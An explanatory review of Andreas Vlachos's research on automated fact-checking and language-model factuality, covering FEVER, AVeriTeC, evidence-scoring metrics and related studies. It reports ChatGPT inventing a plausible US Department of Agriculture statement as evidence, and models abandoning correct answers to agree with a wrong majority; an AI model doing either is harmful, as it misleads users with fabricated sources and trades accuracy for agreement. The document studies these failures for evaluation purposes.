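# Andreas Vlachos's research on the factuality of language-model outputs

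## How evidence is used to check a claim

Automated fact-checking aims to build software that judges whether a statement is true. Andreas Vlachos, professor of Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, has worked on it for more than a decade. He helped create FEVER, a dataset and public competition in which systems must find evidence for their judgements. Since 2023 his group has also tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on both producing statements and checking them. Most of the statements in the group's datasets come from people, which limits how far its results apply to model-written text.

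In this field, a claim is a statement that someone can check against evidence, whether a person or a model wrote it. Evidence is text, a table or an image from an identifiable source. The verdict is the label a checker gives the claim based on the evidence, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a language model's factuality as consistency with real-world facts, which they judge in practice by evidence from the web. Faithfulness is narrower, requiring only that a text agree with a given document, whether or not that document is true. If a newspaper misprints the year a bridge opened as 1932 instead of 1923, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article even though it is false. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but no longer faithful. Hallucination is plausible model output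 that is false or has no source to support it, so the term covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness.

### Why a verdict needs evidence

In the slides for his talk *Fact-checking as a conversation*, Vlachos starts from the claim that "The United Kingdom has ten times Italy's number of immigrants." A table beside it shows that Italy had 4.92 million immigrants in 2014, 5.01 million in 2015 and 5.03 million in 2016, while the United Kingdom had 5.05, 5.42 and 5.64 million. The ratio for 2016 is 5.64 / 5.03, or about 1.1, so the verdict is false. The slide doesn't say whether an immigrant is someone born abroad or someone with a foreign passport. A careful checker would want to know, but a different definition is unlikely to raise the ratio to 10.

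Other claims are harder to label true or false. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, discuss a British chancellor's statement that real household disposable income was rising. Income was higher in 2012 than in 2011, but lower in the latest four quarters than in the four before them. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the statement "half true", but a reader who sees only that verdict learns very little about household income.

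Vlachos demands evidence along with the label for two reasons. First, a label alone adds little to a discussion that is supposed to be based on facts. Someone who believes the immigration claim has no reason to drop it on reading "false", but may do so on seeing the two columns of figures. Vlachos (2022) made the same point in an earlier version of *Fact-checking as a conversation*: "Can't convince otherwise." Second, evidence lets other people check the fact-check, including its choice of year and its definitions. This matters more when a machine gives the verdict, because the label alone doesn't show whether the machine judged soundly or guessed correctly by luck.

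In 2014 Vlachos and Riedel held that users would trust a verdict only if it came with an analysis like those journalists provide. They sketched how a system might produce one by extracting a statement, constructing questions about it, finding the answers in relevant sources and reaching a verdict from them. But they limited the task itself to predicting the verdict, since they saw no easy way to define the correct analysis, and their dataset held only 106 claims. By the time of Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos's *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), retrieving evidence and producing a justification had become standard parts of the task, largely through FEVER, alongside detecting claims and predicting a verdict.

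### FEVER

*FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), presents 185,445 claims for systems to check against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Annotators wrote these claims instead of collecting ones made in public life. They took a sentence from a popular page, wrote short claims from it and then altered them by negating them, swapping one entity for another, making them more general or more specific, or paraphrasing them. Different annotators, who did not know the original sentence, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

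The labels describe how a claim relates to Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting, and they told annotators not to use their own knowledge. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships, so without more explicit evidence the right label for "Shakira is Canadian" is "not enough info".

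A typical system finds documents, selects sentences from them, and compares those sentences with the claim to give a verdict. The baseline that Thorne and colleagues built took the five pages whose wording best matched the claim, then the five best-matching sentences. Checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two sentences, one from a page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one from a page that identifies that county as the most populous. About 17% of the claims require combining sentences in this way.

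FEVER's scoring rule gives no credit for a correct label with wrong evidence. For a supported or refuted claim, a system must return at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators recorded, so returning only one of the Los Angeles pair is not enough. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so blind guessing gets a third of the labels right, and a correct label alone is weak evidence that the system found or understood anything. The rule cut the baseline's accuracy from 50.91% to 31.87%, slightly below the 33.33% a system would get by always answering "not enough info", which requires no evidence. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the failures by hand. The baseline had retrieved no correct evidence in 58% of them and had given the right label without adequate evidence in 29%.

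The rule sometimes penalizes a system unfairly. Annotators had a suggested limit of two or three minutes per claim and found only about 72% of the evidence that colleagues without a time limit found. In 22% of the failures that Thorne and colleagues examined, the baseline system had found evidence that the annotators had missed.

FEVER also became a shared task, a public competition in which teams build systems for the same data. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 23 teams took part and that the best score was 64.21%. Most teams kept the three steps and improved individual components. By 2022, according to Vlachos, the best score had reached 76.89%.

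Vlachos acknowledges the limits of such a score. The evidence comes only from Wikipedia, and the claims look very different from those that fact-checkers handle. His group's later AVeriTeC dataset addresses this gap by using real-world claims. The retrieved sentences also don't show how a system got from the evidence to the verdict. The group's proofs in natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on phrases, are meant to show this.

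### From single claims to a generated answer

FEVER claims can be checked as written, because the annotation guidelines called for one fact about one named entity and forbade pronouns. A chatbot's answer doesn't follow these rules, so a checker must first split it into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, a step researchers call decontextualisation. The checker then searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each claim, much as in FEVER.

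This invented answer to a question about the Statue of Liberty contains three claims: "The Statue of Liberty stands in New York Harbor. Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it, and its dedication took place in 1896."

| Claim, able to stand alone | Evidence from an encyclopedia entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Statue of Liberty stands in New York Harbor. | The statue is on Liberty Island in New York Harbor. | Supported |
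| Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed the Statue of Liberty. | The designer was Bartholdi. | Supported |
| The dedication of the Statue of Liberty took place in 1896. | The dedication took place on October 28, 1886. | Refuted |

Without the rewriting, a search for "its dedication took place in 1896" could return results about any monument dedicated that year. The evidence supports two of the three claims, so the answer's factual precision is 67%.

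Precision alone rewards saying little, because an answer that stopped after the first sentence would score 100%. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore combine it with recall. Precision is P = S/C, where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and C is the total number of claims in it. Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims that models produce for questions in the same domain. The answer's score is 2PR/(P + R). If K is 4, the three-claim answer has P = 2/3 and R = 1/2 and scores about 0.57, while the one-sentence answer has P = 1 and R = 1/4 and scores 0.40.

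Groups other than Vlachos's built the well-known scoring systems of this kind. Min and colleagues built FActScore in 2023, and Wei and colleagues built SAFE in 2024. Song, Kim and Iyyer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built VeriScore, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built VERIFY, whose labels (supported, unsupported, undecidable) are similar to FEVER's.

Extracting claims from a text can introduce errors. Song and colleagues found that FActScore had extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography, with no indication of whose credits these were. SAFE extracted the claim that betacyanin, the pigment in beetroot, "is like a superhero cape". No search can establish whether that is true, but a model loses marks for it anyway. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Even a verifiable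 claim may lack support without being false. When annotators checked 320 verifiable claims from model answers against search results, they found support for only 55%. Many of the rest were inconclusive, some because they mentioned details such as "a systematic review" without identifying it.

### The group's work on extraction and rewriting

Vlachos and his colleagues have also worked on these early steps, but using texts written by people. In *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) considered a journalist who has a whole article but time to check only one of its claims. Scoring a chatbot's answer requires checking every claim, so only part of their method applies there.

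The method first uses a summarisation model to rank sentences by how central they are to the document, and drops any that repeat a higher-ranked one. It then generates questions about the names, nouns and verbs in each remaining sentence, answers them from the whole document, and passes the answers to a model that rewrites the sentence. Finally, a classifier picks the rewritten sentence most worth checking. In one news article, the method rewrote "Bird is scrapping thousands of e-scooters in the Middle East" as a sentence about "California scooter sharing start-up Bird", which makes clear that Bird is a company.

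Deng and colleagues tested this method on 1,231 web documents that were the sources of claims chosen by professional fact-checkers. Its top-ranked sentence was the central one (the closest in wording to the fact-checkers' claim) 47.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% for ClaimBuster, an established tool that scores each sentence separately, and 42.3% for taking the document's first sentence. A fact-checking professional who looked at 50 documents judged 68% of the new method's choices related to the article's central idea, against 24% of ClaimBuster's. The gap was smaller for sentences judged worth checking, at 44% against 36%. Rewriting the sentences helped less than selecting them did. It raised the precision of evidence retrieval by about one percentage point on average, partly because the method changed only 21 of the 149 sentences in that test.

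Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, used large language models for the rewriting. The model splits the sentence and its surrounding paragraph into small units of meaning, marks the units that a reader could not understand alone, finds the units elsewhere that explain them, and adds those explanations to the sentence. "The copper statue, a gift from the people of France", for example, becomes the Statue of Liberty on Liberty Island. Selection matters because the paragraphs average 137 words and a sentence typically needs only six of them; with GPT-4o, the method narrowed the context to 23 words. On the 2024 claim-extraction data, the rewritten sentences were closer to the fact-checkers' wording than the older method's were, with a character-overlap score of 28.3 out of 100 against 26.4. A perfect score is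 not possible because fact-checkers often add information that the original document lacks.

A rewritten sentence is itself model output and can contain errors. One example that Deng and colleagues present as a success concerns a soap-opera role that Eileen Davidson played from 1982 to 1988 and resumed in 1999, after two others had filled it. The rewritten sentence says that Davidson originated the role "before departing in 1988, until Davidson's return in 1999". It omits the two replacements, which leaves "until" with nothing to modify. A checker given this sentence would be checking a slightly different claim from the original.

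The group's benchmark in *Multimodal Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Teo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures that risk directly. It contains 732 social media posts with text and images, each paired with the claim that fact-checkers drew from it. The researchers asked three multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to extract the claim from each post. A fourth model scored the results for similarity to the fact-checkers' version, faithfulness to the post and whether the claim made sense alone. The model output under test is the extracted claim, but the faithfulness score does not measure its factuality, because the fourth model is told to assume that the post is true. If a post repeated the immigration claim and a model extracted it exactly, the model would get full marks for faithfulness even though the claim is false.

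Literal extraction can miss what a post implies. One post showed a picture of a combined COVID-19 and influenza test kit with the caption "Packaging update". Fact-checkers read this as an insinuation that the two diseases are the same, but one of the models extracted the claim that a company sells such a kit. Teo and colleagues therefore developed MICE, a method that has the model identify a post's intent, tone and context before extracting claims. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity to the fact-checkers' claims rose only slightly, from 3.21 to 3.25 on a four-point scale, and the share of fully faithful claims fell from 70.5% to 54.9%.

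The judge's errors may explain that fall, although it looks like a result of inferring what posts imply. Four of the co-authors scored 100 claims from 50 posts in which intent was critical, without knowing which method had produced each claim. Their agreement with the judge on faithfulness was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rated 81% of MICE's claims fully faithful, against 76% for the simpler method. The judge ranked the methods in the opposite order, with 48% for MICE and 68% for the simpler method.

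## ChatGPT answering without sources

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could supply from memory the evidence needed to judge a claim. The claims came from people, and ChatGPT produced the evidence and the verdicts.

### The AVeriTeC dataset

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Of 20 claims sampled at random, 11 came from social media posts and four from politicians' speeches. Annotators took each claim from a fact-checker's article and added whatever a reader would need to understand it. For example, they specified that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" referred to Nigeria.

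A second annotator broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, with a link for each answer. Claims have 2.6 questions on average. One claim about a health commissioner's pay had four, one each about the salaries of the commissioner, a governor, the vice president and Anthony Fauci. A third annotator, who could not see the article, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If this verdict differed from the second annotator's, new annotators repeated both steps, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again.

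The dataset has FEVER's three verdicts and a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The fourth covers claims on which sources disagree and true claims that mislead by leaving out context. Because journalists tend to pick claims that look false, 62% of the test claims have the verdict "refuted".

Evidence also had to predate the claim, since a system could otherwise find a later fact-check and copy its verdict. This rule holds only approximately, because Google sometimes gets a page's publication date wrong, and annotators who couldn't find a claim's date used the date of the fact-checking article, which may be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set (the 500 claims set aside for tuning systems) came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

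### How the AVeriTeC score works

Like FEVER's scoring rule, the AVeriTeC score gives credit for a verdict only if the evidence is adequate. For N claims:

AVeriTeC score = (1/N) × Σ 1[v̂ᵢ = vᵢ and uᵢ ≥ λ]

Here v̂ᵢ is the system's verdict on claim i, vᵢ is the annotators' verdict, uᵢ is the score for the system's evidence and λ is a threshold, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend setting at 0.25. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts match and the evidence score reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system checks ten claims and gets eight verdicts right, but only three of those eight come with evidence that reaches the threshold. Its verdict accuracy is 0.8, but its AVeriTeC score is 0.3.

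Scoring the evidence is harder than in FEVER, where every system searched the same Wikipedia pages. On the open web, many pages give the same fact in different words. The first version of the score therefore used METEOR, a measure from machine translation that rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, counting shared words, word stems and synonyms. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists, pairs the system's questions and answers with the human ones so that the total overlap is as large as possible. The evidence score, called Hungarian METEOR, is that total divided by the number of human question-answer pairs:

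u = (1/|Y|) × max Σ METEOR(ŷ, y)

Y is the set of human pairs, and the sum runs over the matched items. If annotators wrote two pairs, a system produced three, and the best matching gives overlaps of 0.4 and 0.2, then u = 0.3. The unmatched third pair does not lower the score, because extra questions can be useful, but no system may submit more than ten. The researchers calculated u for the questions alone and again for the questions joined to their answers. They used only the second score to decide whether a verdict counts. Later versions of the competition replaced this measure with Ev2R, in which a language model compares the facts.

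### The ChatGPT test

Schlichtkrull and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, without access to search. They prompted it to fact-check a claim, think step by step, and give a justification followed by one of four labels: "true", "false", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The printed prompt includes no request for questions or sources, so it does not show how the researchers obtained the questions they scored.

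They compared ChatGPT with their own retrieval baseline. The baseline searches Google using the claim and questions that BLOOM, an open language model, generates. It then selects three sentences as evidence and classifies whether each one supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. A version without search generates questions but leaves them unanswered. The last column of the table gives the AVeriTeC score at the 0.25 threshold.

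| System | Questions | Questions with answers | Verdicts with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Retrieval baseline | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Human evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Human evidence scores 1.00 because the test compares it with itself. The baseline's verdict component has an accuracy of 0.49 when given that evidence, so even perfect retrieval would have left about half the verdicts wrong.

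Vlachos interprets these results as showing that ChatGPT asks good questions but answers them wrongly because it doesn't retrieve the answers from sources. He adds that it "hallucinates evidence plausibly". One claim in the dataset is that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly labelled this claim as supported, but it invented a statement from the US Department of Agriculture as evidence. That statement gave the same figure for vitamin K but 338% for vitamin A.

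Judged on verdicts alone, ChatGPT did better than the baseline. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 on supported claims, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. On refuted claims the two were close, at 0.71 and 0.69. ChatGPT almost never recognised cherry-picking, scoring 0.02.

### What low overlap proves

When a second group of annotators collected evidence for 100 of the claims again, their questions scored 0.28 against the first group's, and their questions with answers scored 0.22. ChatGPT's questions scored 0.29, so they were about as close to the human ones as one annotator's were to another's. This supports the first half of Vlachos's interpretation.

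The second half is harder to establish from the scores. The annotators' own average of 0.22 is below the 0.25 threshold, which suggests that much of the evidence careful people collect would be rejected. For one claim about alcohol in South Africa, an annotator asked where the country ranked in Africa and found it was ninth of 53. Another asked how much the average person drank and found 7.1 litres. Both answers bear on the claim, but they share few words. ChatGPT's score of 0.16 therefore doesn't prove that its answers were false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues say that the mismatched answers included both correct alternatives and hallucinations, but they don't report how many of each.

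High overlap wouldn't prove that an answer was true, either. Changing "7.1 litres" to "9.1 litres" would barely lower the METEOR score, and the measure doesn't compare an answer with the page it cites. The dandelion case is better evidence of invention because the researchers looked for the statement itself, though a single case can't show how often ChatGPT invents things. The test does establish that ChatGPT's answers came without retrievable sources, so under the group's definition they were not evidence, even when they were true.

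Good questions still help a system that can search. The researchers examined 20 development claims by hand. Searching Google with the claim and the baseline's questions returned useful evidence for nine of them, while searching with the human questions would have returned it for 16.

### Newer models without evidence

The ChatGPT result dates from 2023, but a later model, GPT-4o, also did poorly without evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that it got 53.2% of verdicts right on the development set. InFact, which uses GPT-4o with web documents supplied alongside the dataset, got 72.4%. These figures measure accuracy, so they are not comparable with ChatGPT's AVeriTeC score of 0.10.

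GPT-4o's 53.2% is lower than the 61% a system would have scored by labelling every development claim refuted. Outdated training data is unlikely to explain the low score, because the claims date from 2020 and GPT-4o came out in 2024. Evidence probably accounts for much of InFact's 19-point advantage, though InFact also guides the model through several steps. Newer models may contain more knowledge than GPT-4o, but a correct verdict from memory would still give readers no evidence to check.

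### Plausible and true

Invented evidence can convince people because it fits what they know about the world. In *PROBELM*, Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can judge this kind of plausibility separately from truth. They collected facts that entered Wikidata, a public database, after a model's training data ended. For each fact, they generated ten less plausible alternatives from details that rarely occur together in the database. For example, the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who had played for a Spanish club since 2007, became a Spanish citizen on 26 July 2011. A model whose training data ended the day before should rate "Marcelo is Spanish" as more plausible than "Marcelo is Chinese", although both were false then.

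The researchers ranked the 11 statements by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, without having the models write anything. They then checked whether the new fact came first, which would happen 9.09% of the time by chance. Among ten open models with 14 million to 7 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B did best, putting the new fact first in 44% to 53% of cases, depending on the form of the prompt. BLOOM-560M fell slightly below chance on one form, at 8.78%.

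Yuan and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy and a sense of plausibility don't necessarily go together. Their main example is Pythia-14M, which came ninth on this test but first on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. This is weak evidence that the model knows facts but can't judge plausibility, because it came last or next to last on the four other benchmarks they ran. In three of the four model families with several sizes, the smallest model also had the highest TruthfulQA score. A very small model may do well on TruthfulQA because it never learned the misconceptions.

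### Giving way to a wrong majority

A model can also give a correct answer and then change it without seeing any evidence. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave up a correct answer after a group agreed on a wrong one. The researchers took questions that each model had answered correctly and placed each one in a scripted conversation where one to nine other participants all gave the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge when asked alone, but switched to King's College after the others chose it. The conformity level is the share of questions on which the model adopts the group's answer.

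The tests covered versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All of them conformed to some degree, and generally more as the group grew. Llama 3's accuracy changed little when the other participants gave random answers, so the cause was the group's agreement, not the conversation format. Models also conformed more when they were less confident in their original answers. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correlation between Llama 3's accuracy and its conformity was −0.777.

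Disagreement reduced the effect even when the dissenter was wrong too. In a related test, the user's question included a wrong answer, such as "Literalis" for the Latin term meaning "word for word". Llama 3 accepted such suggestions on 25.18% of questions. When Zhu and colleagues added a second wrong answer, as in "Literalis or Fidelis", the rate fell to 12.37%.

Later measurements show that models differ widely in how often they conform. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that, when every other participant gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct MMLU answers. A model's knowledge predicted its conformity, but its size did not. Some answers that models kept against one wrong participant changed against four, including 14.7% of those on MMLU. *LLMs Trust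 Their Own* (2026) did find a difference by size, with 27.8% conformity for models of up to 4 billion parameters and 7.1% for those with at least 27 billion, but it included only two models in the group of small models.

### Answering as different people

An average score could hide groups of users for whom a model is less accurate. In *MTPA*, Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos (2025) looked for such groups by building personas from real people's answers to large social surveys. They told models to answer TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions as, for example, a 32-year-old woman from India with particular views on work and family. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.900 without a persona to an average of 0.788 with one, while GPT-5's rose from 0.800 to 0.865.

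Tehenan and colleagues report "hidden pockets of degraded factuality" in their abstract, but their detailed results give this only limited support. GPT-5 scored between 0.840 and 0.890 for personas from ten countries, and its scores for men and women differed by less than one percentage point. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the widest gap, scoring 0.560 with Kenyan personas and 0.340 with Moroccan ones. GPT-5 scored highest with Moroccan personas, so that group was not at a disadvantage with every model. In the body of the paper, Tehenan and colleagues write that demographic details do not fundamentally change factual accuracy.

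Even the changes in the averages may be noise. All four models' scores without a persona are whole tenths, which suggests a very small set of questions. If there were ten, GPT-5's gain would be less than one question. The instructions also asked the models to answer from the persona's perspective, so some wrong answers may reflect role-play rather than a loss of knowledge.

### Questions about the future

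Forecasts can't yet be checked against evidence, so the group also examined how confident models are. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and tested older models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. On yes/no questions, GPT2-XL was right 67% of the time and OLMo-7B-Instruct 65%. Their Brier scores, which here measure the average squared gap between a model's confidence and a confidence level derived from human forecasts, were 0.45 and 0.38 (lower is better). The two models answered different numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), the same researchers paired questions with later news 1,613 times and compared the change in six small models' confidence with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They report that the models often moved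 in the right direction but by much too little, although they also describe the agreement on direction as low. The crowd's forecast is only a stand-in for the right response to the news, since nobody knew the outcome at the time.

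## Language models checking claims with web evidence

The 2023 ChatGPT test used a model that could not search the web. Vlachos's group has since run competitions on AVeriTeC in which every system has to back its verdict with web pages. The claims still come from people, but language models write the questions, answers and verdicts in most systems.

### One claim from search to verdict

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, illustrate their system, HerO 2, with the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. HerO 2 looks for evidence in a knowledge store, a fixed collection of web documents that the AVeriTeC organisers supply for each claim. First, a small language model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim. The system uses this article as its search query because, even if the article is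 wrong, it probably resembles useful pages more than the claim does. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of texts as lists of numbers, then picks the ten documents closest to the article.

A second model, Qwen3 8B, condenses each document into a paragraph. According to one of these summaries, an image of the letter circulated in June 2011 and came from Scoopertino, a website that makes up news about Apple. From this summary, the model generates the question "Was the letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs genuine?" and the answer that it was not, because it came from a satirical article. A larger model trained on AVeriTeC claims uses up to ten such question-answer pairs to choose one of the four verdicts, and this pair supports "refuted".

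Many other systems write questions first and search with them. Several leading teams in 2024 considered this step essential, but the top two in 2025 managed without it, partly because the organisers had already used questions to build the store of web pages. For each claim, the organisers ran Google searches based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers. They also searched for similar people, dates and events to bring in distracting pages, and added the annotators' own sources. The 2025 store has an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, 593 of them with usable text. On the 20 claims that the group examined by hand, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while the organisers' full set of searches found it for 19.

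A system using the store therefore has an easier search than a fact-checker on the open web, who doesn't know the right questions in advance. The store also has gaps. Papelo, a team in the 2024 competition, found that the organisers' software had failed to capture at least one of the annotators' documents correctly for 297 of the 500 development claims.

### The 2024 competition

In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report 21 entries, 18 of which beat the baseline's AVeriTeC score of 11%. The team TUDA_MAI won with 63%, using InFact, the GPT-4o system that also did well on the development claims. Seven of the top eight teams used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The exception, HUMANE, came second with 57% using Llama 3 models, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run them).

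Models that write answers can invent them, as ChatGPT had, so the organisers read 20 answers from each of the top four teams. They chose these from answers that an automatic check had failed to match to the cited page. The page supported all 20 of TUDA_MAI's answers, which copied text directly, 19 of HUMANE's, 17 of CTU AIC's and 12 of Dunamu-ml's. Errors typically arose when the system wrote its answer, for example by taking a snippet out of context. The result measures whether model-written text is faithful to a page, not whether it is factual.

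The evidence scores were much less informative. Participants rated 278 pieces of evidence from the competing systems. Their ratings for relevance and for coverage of the annotators' evidence each had a correlation of about 0.01 with the METEOR-based score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Submitting each question three times raised the baseline's AVeriTeC score by half a point. The knowledge store for some claims also included the published fact-check of that same claim, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed these fact-checks only afterwards. The ranking of teams still roughly matched the human ratings, so the competition probably identified the better systems even though its evidence scores were not very informative about individual claims.

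### The 2025 competition

The organisers changed the rules in 2025 because commercial models are expensive for fact-checking organisations and can change without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe the new rules in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Teams submitted their systems, and the organisers ran them on a single machine without outside connections.

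| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models allowed | Any | Open-weight only |
| Hardware | No set limit | One GPU with 23 GB of memory |
| Time per claim | No set limit | One minute on average |
| Test claims | 2,214, dating up to August 2023 | 1,000 new ones from 2024 |
| Evidence test | METEOR overlap of at least 0.25 | Ev2R recall above 0.5 |
| Entries | 21 | 7 |
| Entries above the baseline | 18 | 6 |
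| Best score | 63% (TUDA_MAI) | 33.17% (CTU AIC) |

The evidence test, the constraints and the claims all changed, so the fall from 63% to 33.17% doesn't mean that systems got worse. The 2025 baseline shows how much these changes matter. The HUMANE system scored 57% in 2024, and the baseline, a smaller, faster version of it, scored 20.23%.

CTU AIC won with Qwen3-14B, the largest model that fit on the GPU uncompressed, and took 54 seconds per claim. When the organisers replaced Qwen with GPT-4o, the score fell to 26.9%. This is weak evidence that the open model was better, because nobody had adapted the system's prompts to GPT-4o, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 31.76%. Qwen3 was also probably trained on text from after the test claims appeared, so some of its correct verdicts may have come from its training data.

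Numerical claims were especially hard, with scores averaging 0.16, compared with 0.30 for claims about events and properties. In 2024, both had averaged 0.29. Akhtar and colleagues think the new evidence test contributed to this gap, which makes sense because a wrong number barely changes a score on the earlier test, METEOR. Claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" were also especially hard, and no team scored above 0.1 on them.

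### How Ev2R scores evidence

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, replaced the comparison of words with a comparison of facts. A language model first splits the annotators' evidence, known as the reference, into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make a single point. It then decides, for each fact, whether the system's evidence supports it. The score is recall:

recall = (reference facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all reference facts)

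In the 2025 competition, a correct verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5. Ev2R can also calculate precision, the share of the system's facts that the reference supports, but the organisers left it out so that, as under METEOR, extra evidence would not lower a system's score. They also kept the limit of ten questions and answers.

Take an invented claim that a city doubled its bus fleet between 2015 and 2020. The reference contains four facts, and three systems submit different evidence:

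- System A: "The city council reports 200 buses in 2015 and 260 in 2020."
- System B: "The city council reports 200 buses in 2015 and 400 in 2020."
- System C: "The transport ministry found that the fleet grew by 30% between 2015 and 2020."

| Reference fact | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city had 200 buses in 2015. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The city had 260 buses in 2020. | Yes | No | No |
| The figures come from the city council. | Yes | Yes | No |
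| In 2020, 40 of the buses were electric. | No | No | No |
| **Recall** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0** |

System A passes. System B fails because of one wrong number, although its wording is almost identical to A's. System C also fails, even though 30% growth is enough to refute the claim.

### Two objections to Ev2R

The model doing the scoring may share the mistakes of the models it judges, but its task is easier because it only compares two texts and doesn't have to find out what is true. To test the automatic score, participants in 2025 rated 198 pieces of evidence from other teams. Their ratings correlated with the score at about 0.40 for coverage of the reference and 0.24 for relevance to the claim. That is far better than METEOR's result, but still too weak to trust the score on any single claim. The score's ranking of teams again roughly matched the human ratings.

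Akhtar and colleagues also describe evidence that contradicted the reference's numbers but scored highly because its wording was similar. Ev2R should prevent this error. But their description matches one in the 2024 report almost word for word, so it may be about METEOR instead.

The other objection is that good evidence may differ from the reference, as system C's does. Ev2R doesn't solve this problem, even for the example Akhtar and colleagues use to justify switching to it, the two annotators' answers about alcohol in South Africa. A national ranking and a number of litres per person are different facts, so neither answer would earn credit against the other. Such cases seem to be common. Human raters judged 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but said that 41% of it covered little or none of the reference. A low recall score therefore doesn't show that the evidence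 was bad, and the AVeriTeC score probably underestimates how often systems find adequate evidence.

### Statistics and images

Many political claims depend on which years the speaker chooses. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) tests this with 400 time series from the website Our World in Data, such as annual emissions or economic output by country. The dataset first had 287 claims made by people, and the revised version has 304. Boris Johnson made one of them in 2021, about the United Kingdom's emissions and economy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly started from 1990 but stopped at 2019, and the figures up to that year support the claim. The annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures.

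A system must choose the relevant series, years and countries, and give a verdict with an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.57% of verdicts right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 62.86%, a difference of two claims out of 280. Labelling every claim as refuted would get about 54% right. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't show what the best systems can do now.

Finding the right data was a large part of the difficulty. Strong and Vlachos graded data selection by multiplying a score for choosing the right series by the overlap between the chosen years and the annotators' years. Gemini averaged only 27.87 out of 100 on this measure. Llama 3.1 8B selected so much data that it exceeded its input limit on 42.5% of the claims.

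They also used Ev2R to compare the models' explanations with the annotators'. Gemini scored 47.36 and GPT-5.2 scored 46.51. The objection to models judging models is stronger here, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was from the same family as the top scorer. Annotators could also include numerical statements suggested by GPT-4o in their explanations, so parts of those explanations may be model-written.

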